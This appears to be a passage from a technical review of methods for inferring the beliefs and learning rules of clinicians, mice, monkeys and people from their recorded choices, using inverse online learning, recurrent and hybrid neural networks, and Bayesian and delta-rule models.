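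The inference network may use later data because the clinician's eighth and ninth choices are evidence of the belief held before the seventh patient, even though that belief doesn't depend on them. Krishnan and colleagues show that the exact posterior over a hidden state depends on all later observations, and that the previous state summarises everything earlier. The inference network therefore needs only the previous memory and the rest of the record. Chan and colleagues summarise the rest of the record with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which runs backwards from the last case.

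The model also learns its update rule from this penalty. If clinicians regularly refuse after two failures, the inference network has to depart from the memory network's prediction each time, which incurs the penalty. Training can avoid this by changing the memory network to predict a negative effect after two failures. Departures that follow no pattern remain in *q* and in Σ.

A fair test of prediction, however, has to run the memory network forwards from past cases only, because the inference network's guess already depends on the choice that the observer wants to predict.

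### Bayes' rule as one case among many

The memory can hold any summary that the network is able to update. For the clinician with a new treatment and an old one that works 55% of the time, these four would all fit into one or two numbers:

| Agent | Memory | New memory after outcome y | Perceived effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | S, F | S + y, F + (1 − y) | S/(S + F) − 0.55 |
| Counts each failure twice | S, F | S + y, F + 2(1 − y) | S/(S + F) − 0.55 |
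| Delta rule | Q | Q + α(y − Q) | Q − 0.55 |
| Two learning rates | Q | Q + α⁺(1 − Q) after a success, Q − α⁻Q after a failure | Q − 0.55 |

The memory does not change when the patient gets the old treatment. A large enough network can closely approximate each of these updates if the counts stay within a limited range. Nothing in the training objective favours the update in the first row, so if the fitted rule resembles Bayes' rule, the resemblance was learned from the data rather than assumed.

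Bayes' rule needs much more memory when cases have many features. An agent that learns linear weights by exact Bayesian updating has to store a mean and a covariance for each action, which takes *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2 numbers for *d* features. That is 20 numbers for five features and 495 for thirty. Chan and colleagues write the memory as a vector with one entry per feature. Taken literally, this leaves room for one set of weights but not for a covariance, so the model would be biased towards simpler learners before it was fitted to any data.

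### Experiments on a fitted memory

The numbers in a fitted memory have no meaning of their own, since doubling them all and adjusting the other networks to match would leave every prediction unchanged. An observer therefore has to experiment on the model to find out what update rule it has learned. The observer picks a reference patient, runs a history through the memory network, and notes the perceived effect for that patient, then changes one thing in the history, runs it again, and compares the two effects.

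Starting from four recoveries followed by two failures, the four learners would respond as follows.

| Agent | Last failure becomes a recovery | First recovery becomes a failure | Both failures move to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Counts each failure twice | +0.167 | −0.136 | 0 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.3 | +0.300 | −0.050 | +0.388 |
| α⁺ = 0.15, α⁻ = 0.30 | +0.228 | −0.068 | +0.244 |

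Reordering the outcomes is the cleanest test of recency because it changes only their positions. Flipping single outcomes can mislead, because the clinician who counts failures twice responds more to a change in the last outcome than in the first, despite having no recency bias.

These experiments should not use the inference network, because the recorded choices followed the real history, not the altered one. Altered histories should also resemble ones in the record. Few clinicians continue with a treatment that fails twice at the start, so the model will have learned little about what those who do continue choose next, and its predictions for that history may be unreliable. As a control, the observer can simulate a Bayesian clinician who faces the recorded patients, fit the same model to the simulated choices and repeat the experiments. If the model fitted to the simulated choices also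 reacts to order, the fitting process must be producing some of the effect.

### A test on simulated agents

In the appendix to their paper, Chan and colleagues tested the model on simulated agents whose beliefs they knew. Each agent saw cases with five features, chose between two actions by the logistic rule, and then updated its weights for the chosen action:

w ← w − λ(ŷ − y)x

Here ŷ is the outcome the agent predicted and λ is its learning rate. With a single feature that always equals 1, this is the delta rule.

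The simulation produced 10,000 series of 50 choices each. The model correctly identified which action the agent thought was better 99% of the time. An estimate of the true treatment effect, which doesn't change over time, matched the agent's belief only 52% of the time. Chan and colleagues say they designed the example to make existing approaches fail, and there is no reason to expect an estimate of the truth to match the beliefs of an agent that is still mistaken.

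The 99% is still good evidence that the model can follow changing beliefs when it has half a million choices and its assumptions hold. But it measures only whether the model got the direction of the perceived effect right. These agents have a built-in recency bias because they use a constant learning rate although the true weights don't change. The test doesn't show whether the fitted memory had the right learning rate, or whether an observer could have used that memory to tell these agents from Bayesians.

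### Decisions about donor livers

The main application is to offers of donor livers in the United States. Clinicians accept or refuse each offer in consultation with the patient, and the outcome is how long the patient survives. After removing incomplete records, Chan and colleagues had data on about 500,000 patients at 31 centres. They trained the model on 114,314 patients at one centre, used a second centre to choose its settings, and tested it on 14,295 patients at a third.

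The comparison used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen refused one. The model's AUC was 0.824. A deep network that imitated the clinicians with a fixed policy scored 0.803, and a linear imitator scored 0.798. A method that assumed the clinicians knew the true effect of accepting scored 0.553, little better than chance.

The model correctly orders about 21 more pairs in every thousand than the deep imitator, which is notable because it uses only a linear rule at any one moment. However, the imitators could use only the present offer, while the model could also use earlier offers, decisions and outcomes. The comparison suggests that the past helps to predict decisions, but it doesn't show that clinicians were learning from outcomes. One could test that by fitting the same model without the outcomes and measuring how much worse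 it does.

Results from three other medical datasets are inconclusive because the datasets don't record outcomes, so Chan and colleagues used the patient's next state instead. The results also varied a lot. For antibiotics in intensive care, the model's AUC was 0.686 ± 0.092.

To examine the beliefs themselves, Chan and colleagues plotted the relative weight of each feature at two-year intervals for the centre on which they had trained the model. The MELD score was the main consideration when it came into use in 2002, and its weight then declined. They link the decline to clinicians' reluctance to rely on a single score, and to a practice of refusing offers even for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. In their study of which patients received livers, Hüyük and colleagues also found that components of the score gained importance and then lost some of it.

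The decline is hard to interpret because the model's inputs include creatinine, INR and bilirubin as well as the MELD score that combines them. If some of the weight moves from the score to its components, the score appears to matter less even though the decisions hardly change. An observer could check for this by raising all four inputs together, as they would be in a sicker patient, and measuring the change in the perceived effect.

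Chan and colleagues also measured how far the boundary between accepting and refusing moved after each outcome. After a refusal, a bad outcome moved the boundary further than a good one did and made the next refusal less likely. This makes sense, because a patient's death after a refusal is some reason to accept more offers. The result contrasts with the warfarin study by Choudhry and colleagues, in which physicians showed no clear reaction to strokes in untreated patients.

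### Outcomes that arrive too late

The timing of the outcomes weakens this result. The memory network receives each outcome before the next decision, but survival takes time to observe. If the training centre's 114,314 records covered twenty years, there were about 16 a day. A death one week after a refusal would come after about 110 more decisions, and the model would treat the clinicians as reacting to it before it happened. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death very soon after the decision, but even a death the next day would come after many of the decisions that the model links to it. It would be better to give the network each outcome on the date when the clinicians could have learned of it.

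At least one of the model's inputs, cold ischaemia time, has a similar problem. This is how long the liver spends outside a body before the transplant. Clinicians can only estimate it when deciding on an offer, so using the final figure makes the assumption of mutual observability less plausible.

The model also describes the policy of a whole centre, because the data didn't identify individual clinicians. Suppose a centre has two clinicians who never change their minds. One accepts 80% of typical offers and the other 40%, and they take turns in shifts of equal length. After a refusal, the stricter one is probably on duty, so the chance that the centre accepts the next offer is about 50%, compared with about 67% after an acceptance. In a model of the centre, willingness to accept would therefore depend on the previous decision, although neither clinician has learned anything. Chan and colleagues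 point out that the method would work equally well on individuals if the data identified them.

### Representing a bias and measuring one

Chan and colleagues argue that their flexible memory can model common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent or very negative events. They cite Hertwig and Erev's review, which offers only partial support for the first bias and almost none for the second. The model can represent both, as the table of memories above shows. But to measure a bias, an observer also needs to know what an unbiased agent would have done, and the larger shift after bad outcomes doesn't reveal that.

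Consider a Bayesian clinician who expects a treatment to work 80% of the time, with counts of (8, 2). A success raises the estimate to 9/11, or 0.818, and a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.727. The estimate falls by 0.073 after a failure but rises by only 0.018 after a success, so bad news moves this clinician four times as far as good news. In general, for a Bayesian with a beta prior and an estimate of *p*,

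shift after a failure / shift after a success = p/(1 − p)

When *p* is 0.8, the ratio is 4 whatever the size of the counts, and it is also 4 for a delta rule with a single learning rate. A failure changes both agents' estimates more than a success does simply because it is more surprising.

The negativity bias is therefore measured by dividing the observed ratio by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's own expectation of success. If failures moved this clinician eight times as far as successes, that would suggest that each failure had twice its proper weight. The observer needs to know *p*, but the fitted model gives only the difference between two expected outcomes. That difference could be 0.075 whether the clinician expected success rates of 0.80 and 0.725 or of 0.20 and 0.125. In the first case an unbiased clinician's ratio for the better treatment would be 4, and in the second it would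 be 0.25.

If most patients who refused a liver survived for some time afterwards, an early death would have been more surprising than survival, so even a Bayesian centre would have reacted to it more strongly. Patients who die soon after a refusal are probably also sicker than those who don't, so the two groups of shifts in the liver study may differ because of the patients as well as the outcomes. Changing only the outcome for the same patient in the fitted model would remove the differences between patients, but not the difference in how surprising the outcomes are.

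An observer can detect recency from a well-fitted model alone, without knowing *p*. If the clinician assumes a fixed success rate, reordering the same outcomes should leave the perceived effect unchanged on any scale. Detecting negativity also requires outside evidence about the agent's expectations.

### Beliefs without units

The size of the perceived effect is arbitrary as well, because it appears in the logistic rule only as a product with β. The observer can compare effects between patients or over time if β stays constant, but can't read a fitted effect of 0.075 as 7.5 more expected recoveries per hundred patients. If one feature is a constant, even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because raising that feature's weight and the threshold by the same amount doesn't change any choice.

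Petriconi and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by assuming the observer knows the agent's prior uncertainty and the noise in its rewards. They also simulate agents that keep their beliefs fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, so the observer can estimate each probability from how often the agent picks each option. In the liver data, each memory state leads to only one decision, so Chan and colleagues have to learn from the whole record how memories lead to choices. This is one reason their method needs so much data.

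Perceived optimality also rules out deliberate exploration, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They don't expect clinicians to routinely sacrifice a patient's outcome to learn. If an agent does explore, its growing certainty can appear in the model as a growing belief in the treatment. In the first section, a clinician used Thompson sampling with counts of (5, 3), and an observer who wrongly assumed the logistic rule inferred an estimate of 0.589. With counts of (50, 30), that clinician would choose the new treatment about 92% of the time, and the observer would infer 0.67. The inferred estimate would rise by 0.08, although the clinician's real estimate was 0.625 both times. Chan and colleagues suggest that a future version could count the information expected from an action as part of the outcome that the agent values.

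### Learned update rules in mice

The closest later work, *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025), uses data from mice that learned to turn a wheel to report whether an image was on the left or right of a screen. As in the liver model, a logistic rule turns a weighted sum of features into a choice. The features here are the strength of the image and a constant. A neural network then calculates how the weights change after each trial. In the simpler version, the weights are the only memory, so an observer can read the memory directly. A second version adds a recurrent network, so the size of an update can depend on earlier trials.

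This line of research began with fixed learning rules. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), Zoe Ashwood and colleagues split the changes in an animal's policy into a learning part and a noise part, and compared candidate rules for the learning part. One was REINFORCE, which in its basic form makes a rewarded choice more likely in future, with a larger step if the choice was improbable.

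Liu and colleagues first checked whether their networks could recover rules they had programmed into simulated mice. The simpler version recovered the main features of REINFORCE, including the lack of learning after errors, and it became more accurate with more data. In another simulation, updates were larger if the previous three trials had brought rewards. Only the recurrent version recovered this pattern. Unlike the 99% figure for inverse online learning, these tests check the update rule itself.

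They then trained the models on some of the real mice and predicted the choices of others. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total log-likelihood on new mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Small recurrent network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 |
| Learned update from the current trial | −60,360 |
| The same, with information from the previous trial | −60,168 |
| Learned update with a recurrent network | −59,892 |

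The recurrent version improved on REINFORCE by about 1%, consistently across mice. At the same current weight, its updates were larger after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones, and the difference grew with longer runs. Liu and colleagues didn't compare this with a Bayesian learner. The pattern isn't necessarily a bias, because a mouse still working out what the task is might have good reason to learn more when its recent choices have been succeeding.

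After an error, the fitted weights tended to change in a way that made the same error more likely. Preventing this in REINFORCE lowered its score to −68,532, so the pattern helps predict what mice do. The researchers suggest that it could reflect forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, or a mismatch between the model and the mice. If repetition is the cause, the model represents a habit as part of learning, as a model with two learning rates can do for people.

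Liu and colleagues also fitted each model several times from different random starting points. The predictions were about equally good each time, but the update rules differed modestly. The reaction to errors and the dependence on past rewards appeared in every fit, so an observer can trust them more than the exact shape of any one fitted rule. The method did much worse in simulations where the animal's decision rule multiplied its inputs instead of adding them.

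Like the liver model, this one needs more data than a single learner usually provides, so Liu and colleagues pooled the mice and fitted one rule to all of them. When they pooled simulated animals that followed different rules, the fitted rule fell between theirs, so a pooled rule may not describe any individual animal.

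## Recurrent networks fitted to human and animal choices

The models of liver clinicians and mice in the previous section used a neural network to update the memory but kept a simple formula for turning it into a choice. An observer can also let a recurrent network learn the whole path from past experience to the next choice. After each trial the network takes in the last choice *a* and its reward *r*, updates its state *s*, and gives a probability for every option:

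sₜ = tanh(W₁[aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁] + b₁)

P(next choice) = softmax(W₂sₜ + b₂)

The tanh function keeps each number in the state between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This pushes the network to copy people's mistakes too, unlike training it to earn rewards, which pushes it towards the best behaviour.

The observer then tests the network on people whose choices it was not trained on, and compares its predictions with those of models that researchers wrote by hand. If the network predicts better, the observer examines its state to find out what those models left out.

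### Four options with drifting rewards

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, applied this method to 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial a person saw four pictures, picked one and received between 1 and 100 points. A block lasted 150 trials, during which the average payoff μ of each option drifted independently:

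μₜ ~ N(0.9836 μₜ₋₁ + 0.0164 × 50, 2.8²)

The points varied around this average with a standard deviation of 4. Every person had a different series of payoffs in every block. Eckstein and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the people, used another 10% to choose settings such as network size, and tested them on the remaining 10%.

The best hand-written model was chosen from 48 variants of the delta rule. Besides a learning rate and an inverse temperature, it had a starting estimate, a small constant added at each update, a forgetting rate, and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It scored 60.6% on new people, against 68.3% for the recurrent network and 25% for guessing.

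Eckstein and colleagues describe these scores as the percentage of choices predicted correctly, but they calculate them from the probability *p* that the model gave to each choice the person made:

score = exp(average of ln p)

A model that gave one choice a probability of 0.9 and the next a probability of 0.4 would score 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. Small differences in score compound over many choices. If both models score their averages over a block of 150 choices, the network gives the person's actual sequence about 60 million times the probability that the delta-rule model does.

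### Why a better update rule did not help

People might have updated their estimates in a more complicated way than the delta rule allows, or they might have remembered more than one estimate per option. To find out which, Eckstein and colleagues built a hybrid model. It kept the architecture of the hand-written model but replaced the equations with neural networks. For the chosen option, the new estimate was

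Qₜ₊₁ = f(Qₜ, rₜ)

where *f* could take almost any shape. A delta rule with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes is one possible *f*, and so is a rule in which extreme rewards count for less. A second network converted the last choice into a tendency to repeat it or switch.

This hybrid scored 60.8%, statistically indistinguishable from 60.6%. The fitted *f* was also close to the ordinary delta rule, since the new estimate rose almost in a straight line with both the reward and the old estimate. A large difference between the two learning rates would have bent that line.

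Even a free choice of *f* made no real difference, so the problem was what the memory could hold. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the starting estimate is 50. An option that pays 40 and then 60 ends with an estimate of 52.5, as does one that pays 60 and then 50. Any *f* must then treat the two options alike, because the memory keeps only the 52.5 for each. The estimate can't encode extra information about the history either, because it also determines how likely the person is to choose the option.

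People seem to remember more than this. Eckstein and colleagues looked at cases where someone had chosen the same option twice in a row, and compared those with the same latest reward. People were more likely to choose the option again if its reward had risen than if it had fallen. The delta rule predicts the opposite, since its estimate is 52.5 after rewards of 40 and 60 but 62.5 after 80 and 60. The hybrid with the flexible update made the same wrong prediction.

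The hybrid's failure is not evidence against Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian would also need a larger memory. Someone who knew how the payoffs drifted would have to track their uncertainty about each option as well as its estimated value. Their estimate would move about 49% of the way towards each new reward if they chose the option on every trial, but about 83% of the way if they had ignored it for ten trials. The preference for rising rewards does count against this particular Bayesian, whose estimate would be higher after rewards of 80 and then 60 than after 40 and then 60. But a person who expected trends to continue could prefer the rising option and still update by Bayes' rule.

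### The memories that closed the gap

Eckstein and colleagues then enlarged the memory in two further hybrids, which they call Context-ANN and Memory-ANN (ANN stands for artificial neural network).

| Model | What determines an option's new estimate | Score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Best delta rule | Its reward and old estimate, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Flexible update | Its reward and old estimate, by any formula | 60.8% |
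| Context-ANN | The same, plus the estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Free recurrent network | All past choices and rewards together | 68.3% |

In Context-ANN, the effect of a 50-point reward can depend on whether the other options seem likely to yield 10 points or 90. Memory-ANN has separate recurrent memories for rewards and choices and adds the results, and its values for unchosen options fade at a constant rate. Despite these constraints, it predicted choices as well as the free network.

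Memory-ANN doesn't use the old estimate. It converts the latest reward into a value along an S-shaped curve, and the memory of past rewards changes the shape of the curve. The main component of that memory controls the curve's steepness, which Eckstein and colleagues interpret as the person's sensitivity to reward. The steepness rose slightly after large rewards and fell slightly after small ones. When the curve was steep, people were especially likely to repeat a choice that had just given a large reward and to abandon one that had given a small reward. They also responded faster, although the model had no information about response times.

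Some other components reflected only the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole history and so could indicate how generous the task had been overall. For several dozen trials after an unusual run of rewards, the model could react differently to a new reward. The same reward also produced a lower value early in a block than later, which encourages exploration at the start.

Simulated choices from Memory-ANN resembled people's choices in other ways. People chose the same option 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 7.5 for Memory-ANN, 5.5 for Context-ANN and 4.5 for the hybrid with only a flexible update. People also often tried all four options one after another, and Memory-ANN came closest to matching how often they did this.

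It isn't clear that any of these stored quantities is a belief. Sensitivity to reward could reflect what a person has come to expect from the task, or just how engaged they are. A person's habit of trying the options in turn helps a model predict their next choice, but it is weak evidence of how much reward they expect from each option.

### Networks with one to four units

A large memory is hard to inspect, and the main component of Memory-ANN's state only partly summarizes that state. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks so small that an observer can plot their whole state. They fitted a separate network to each subject in six tasks, three with animals and three with people. For comparison, they fitted more than 30 hand-written models to the animals and more than ten to the people, including Bayesian and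 reinforcement learning models.

A network with a given number of units predicted choices better than every hand-written model with the same number of changing quantities. For the animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices as well as larger ones did. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, although those with two to four still predicted better than hand-written models of the same size. The advantage was sometimes small. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the hand-written models, but Ji-An and colleagues scored all the models on trials they had not used for fitting.

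In the animal tasks, the networks also beat ideal Bayesian observers that knew exactly how the task worked. In one of these tasks, two monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. A Bayesian observer knows that only one option can be the better one, so it learns as much from a failure of the first as from a success of the second. Either result divides the odds that the first option is the better one by 7/3. A simple delta rule instead changes only the estimate for the option the monkey chose.

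The delta rule also changes its estimate most when a reward is least expected, whereas a Bayesian who is already confident changes little. If we ignore the chance of a swap, a reward raises a Bayesian's belief that an option is the good one from 0.5 to 0.70, but only from 0.05 to 0.11. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, and from 0.05 to 0.335.

To see which rule the monkeys' behaviour resembled, Ji-An and colleagues measured preference as the log odds of choosing one option over the other, and plotted how much it changed after each kind of outcome. In a one-unit network fitted to one monkey, unexpected rewards caused large changes. Failures moved the preference towards indifference, not towards the other option as Bayes' rule would require. Both features are closer to the delta rule, but the learning rate also varied with the strength of the monkey's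 preference, unlike in any of the hand-written models.

In a two-unit network, when an option went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas standard models assume that it drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a delta-rule model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. Other researchers can now test that rule without fitting a network.

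The plots also showed an unfamiliar pattern in rats and mice. In their task, each action usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and either place could give a reward. After a rare transition led to a reward, several animals became roughly indifferent between the actions. None of the hand-written models predicted this pattern, which was stronger in animals that did better at the task.

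Ji-An and colleagues made the same plots for an artificial agent that they had trained to earn rewards in a task of this kind. The agent behaved much like a Bayesian and unlike the animals. But the same outcome could change the same preference by slightly different amounts, depending on what had happened earlier. Exact Bayesian updating in this task would not produce this dependence on history.

*Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* (2025), a second study of swapping rewards, fitted several hybrids to the choices of humans and other primates. Context-ANN predicted the choices best, which again suggests that the values of the alternatives matter. This is plausible for a task in which one option gets worse when the other gets better, but the memory that works best in one task may not work best in another.

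### How much data a network needs

Ji-An and colleagues' networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each subject before they beat the hand-written models. Animals often provide that many, but the people in these tasks made only 150 to 200 choices each. Eckstein and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting one network to everybody, and its advantage over the delta rule grew as they added training data.

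Ji-An and colleagues found a way to give each subject a separate network. They trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects' choices, with a label identifying each subject, and then trained a small "student" network for each subject to match the teacher's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 is more informative than the single choice it led to, so the student can learn from fewer trials. For a representative mouse, the number of trials needed to beat the best hand-written model fell from 3,000 to 350. However, because the teacher learned from everyone, a student with a short record may pick up other subjects' habits.

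### Separating learning from noise

An animal's behaviour can change without the animal having learned anything. This is why *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* splits changes in behaviour into learning and noise. Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to 78,000 choices by 13 mice learning the wheel-turning task from the previous section. Each mouse has one weight for the image and one for its bias towards a side, and every change in a weight is the sum of learning *v* and random noise η:

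wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = vₜ + ηₜ

On average, only 30% of the change in the weights was in the direction given by REINFORCE, the rule that makes rewarded choices more likely. Ashwood and colleagues then subtracted a baseline β from the reward *r*:

v = α(r − β) ε(1 − p)x

Here *p* is the probability of the choice the mouse made, *x* is the input for that weight, and ε is 1 for a choice to the right and −1 for a choice to the left. With a separate learning rate α and baseline β for each weight, the figure rose to 92%. If β is negative, r − β is positive even when there is no reward, so the rule makes the mouse more likely to repeat an error. Liu and colleagues later found the same reaction to errors using a neural network that did not have it built in.

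The 92% is an indirect estimate, because nobody can observe the weights and the method has to infer them from the choices and an assumed learning rule. In simulations, Ashwood and colleagues separated learning from noise accurately when they assumed the right rule, but the accuracy depended crucially on that choice. A standard score that penalises extra parameters helped them identify the right rule.

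Liu and colleagues checked their networks against a method that assumes no learning rule and only tracks a mouse's weights as they change. After training on other mice, the networks predicted a new mouse's weights from the images it saw and the choices it made, and the two sets of estimates agreed closely over thousands of trials. This suggests that the learned rule captures real changes in behaviour, though the rule is pooled across animals.

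In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) instead infer a learning rule from one animal at a time. Their models account for learning that favours one side, for forgetting, and for runs of errors in which a mouse reacts badly to being wrong. Geadah and Pillow also found that the animals' learning rates changed during training. An observer who assumes a constant rate could therefore mistake a change in how fast an animal learns for a change in what it has experienced.

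### Training on simulated agents

Sometimes an observer has a model of the agent but no practical way to calculate the model's hidden variable. In one task, a person sees three coloured arrows, each pointing left or right, and has to work out which colour to follow. The observer sees only whether the person chose left or right, and two or three arrows may point that way.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, handle such cases by simulation. They generate up to 9,000 series of 720 trials from the assumed model, so they know the hidden variable at every step. They train a recurrent network to recover that variable from the choices and outcomes, then apply the network to real data. The network processes each series forwards and backwards, so it can use later choices as evidence of an earlier state, much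 as the inference network does in inverse online learning.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from five models of learning and attention. It recovered hidden variables about as accurately as standard methods where those were available, and it could also handle models for which nobody can write down the probability of a choice. Training took at most half an hour.

Even a perfectly trained network of this kind can only output what the assumed model implies. If it were trained on simulated Bayesian clinicians with a uniform prior, it would make the same error as an observer who fixes Bayes' rule in advance, and would keep outputting 0.625 however often a real clinician refused the new treatment.

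### What better prediction shows

When a recurrent network predicts new people's choices better than a hand-written model, the hand-written model has missed something systematic. Eckstein and colleagues' comparison is unusually strong evidence of this kind because their flexible hybrid represents a whole class of update rules. They also generated artificial choices from each model and checked that they could tell which model had produced them.

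However, the patterns the narrower model missed may have nothing to do with learning. Suppose half of a group repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half repeat it 30% of the time, regardless of the outcomes. With two options, a model that treats everyone alike does best by predicting repetition with a probability of 60%, and it scores 51%. A network that infers each person's type from their first few choices can score 63%. Its state would then hold information about the person's tendency to repeat choices, even though nobody in the example learns anything.

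This matters for Eckstein and colleagues' results because they fitted one set of parameters to the whole group, for both the delta rule and the networks. Their further analyses showed that differences between people do not fully explain Memory-ANN's advantage, though they accept that such differences may explain part of it.

A model can also predict well by combining processes that the agent keeps separate. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) examined seven data sets on how people learn which response to make to each of several pictures. The full pattern required a mixture of a fast, limited working memory and a slow habit, although a delta rule seemed to describe the learning well at first. The habit strengthened whatever response the person had made, whether or not it succeeded, and on this account the habit doesn't store an expected reward. An observer who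 fitted a delta rule would get a series of estimates for every person, but those estimates might not correspond to anything the person believed.

Recovery tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. Ji-An and colleagues fitted their small networks to the choices of simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesians. The networks predicted each agent's choices as well as the model that generated them, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as that model. If the monkeys had updated like one of those simulated Bayesians, the method would probably have revealed it. But such tests cover only the kinds of agent that researchers think to simulate. A network could easily predict the choices of a clinician who gave the new treatment to every third patient regardless of the results, but the network's state would contain the patient's place in the cycle instead of an estimate of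 the success rate.

Evidence from outside the training data can help distinguish a belief from other useful predictors. An observer could ask people what they expect each option to pay, and check whether the network's state predicts their answers better than the record of rewards does. The link that Eckstein and colleagues found with response times is a similar check, but more engaged people might also respond faster, so the link doesn't show that the memory contains a belief about rewards.

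## When different beliefs and preferences explain the same actions

An observer can predict an agent's choices well and still not know why the agent makes them. A clinician who gives up the new treatment after four recoveries and two failures may be giving too much weight to recent patients, may be an exact Bayesian who thinks the success rate is changing, or may have accurate beliefs but strongly dislike failures. All three would make the same choice here, but they would react differently to new evidence or different stakes.

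### Recency as a belief in drift

A delta rule with a fixed learning rate gives too much weight to recent outcomes if the world stays the same. If the world drifts, it can be exactly right. Suppose the clinician measures each patient's improvement *y* on a continuous scale, and the treatment's average effect θ changes a little from one patient to the next:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + drift, with variance q

yₜ = θₜ + noise, with variance r

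If the drift and the noise are both Gaussian, so is the posterior. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this problem, updates its mean μ as follows:

μ ← μ + K(y − μ), where K = P/(P + r)

Here *P* is the variance of the clinician's belief just before the outcome. Each outcome reduces the variance from *P* to (1 − K)P, and the drift then adds *q*. After enough patients these two changes cancel out, so KP = q and *K* settles at a constant value. The filter is then a delta rule with learning rate *K*, and combining the two equations gives

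q/r = K²/(1 − K)

| Learning rate K | Drift variance / noise variance | Standard deviation of drift, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0017 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.129 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 71% |

For yes-or-no outcomes the match is only approximate, but it indicates roughly how much change the agent would have to expect. When a treatment works about 60% of the time, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49. A learning rate of 0.3 would suit a success rate that typically moves by about 18 percentage points between one patient and the next. Changes that large are hard to believe of a drug, though they might be reasonable for an opponent in a game. A learning rate of 0.04 requires a typical change of only 2 points.

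The agent might also expect sudden changes instead of gradual drift. Suppose a Bayesian clinician thinks that before each new patient there is a 10% chance that the success rate has jumped to a new value, with all values equally likely. After four recoveries and then two failures, this clinician gives the next patient a 0.439 chance of recovering, close to the delta rule's 0.431. If the two failures come first, the Bayesian clinician's estimate is 0.705 and the delta rule's is 0.819. With those estimates and an inverse temperature of 20, both clinicians would choose the new treatment at least 95% of the time, so a few choices would not show which rule a clinician was using.

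Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, used an assumption of this kind to explain a common laboratory finding. When people respond to one of two stimuli, they are faster and more accurate if the latest stimulus continues a run of repetitions or alternations, even though the order is random. In the model, people update by Bayes' rule but assume that the probability of a repetition occasionally changes, so they keep reacting to recent patterns however long the task lasts. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed probability would react less and less, which doesn't fit the data. The paper also showed that an exponentially weighted average of recent trials closely approximates the model, and the delta rule uses the same kind of average.

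However, people may instead discount old evidence because precise beliefs take mental resources to maintain. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) uses this assumption to explain an experiment in which people predicted random binary stimuli whose probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The probabilities didn't change during the task, but people's predictions kept fluctuating towards the recent stimuli. Under the paper's assumption, an agent does best by forgetting past observations exponentially, even if it doesn't believe that anything in the world has changed. The model with this assumption also reproduced a less obvious effect, in which some sequences pushed predictions away from the recent stimuli.

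### Which biases can be Bayesian

Economists call a Bayesian with a wrong model of the world "misspecified". In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) work out which biased update rules such an agent could follow. The main condition, which is mild, is that the prior must be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with a positive weight on each. With two hypotheses, this means that if any result raises the agent's belief in one hypothesis, some other result must lower it. This rules out an agent who becomes more confident in a treatment whatever the result.

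In the earlier example of a treatment that is equally likely to work 65% or 45% of the time, one recovery should raise the probability of the higher rate to 0.59, and one failure should lower it to 0.39. A clinician who updates correctly after a recovery but lowers the probability to 0.30 after a failure may have a negativity bias, or may be a Bayesian who thinks the two possible rates are 81% and 57%. Failures are rarer under those rates, so each one is more informative.

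The two accounts differ in how many patients the clinician expects to recover. The misspecified Bayesian expects 69%, while someone who knows the true rates and overreacts to failures expects 55%. Bohren and Hauser call the agent's prediction of its own future beliefs a "belief forecast". They prove that the update rule and the forecast together determine a unique misspecified model, if one exists. When the evidence is richer than a single yes or no, the update rule alone usually fits many models.

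The clinician who counts each failure twice is harder to describe as a Bayesian. This clinician multiplies the prior by θ after a recovery and by (1 − θ)² after a failure. For a Bayesian, the probabilities of recovery and failure would have to be fixed multiples of these factors and add up to 1 for every success rate θ, but such multiples can add up to 1 for at most two values of θ.

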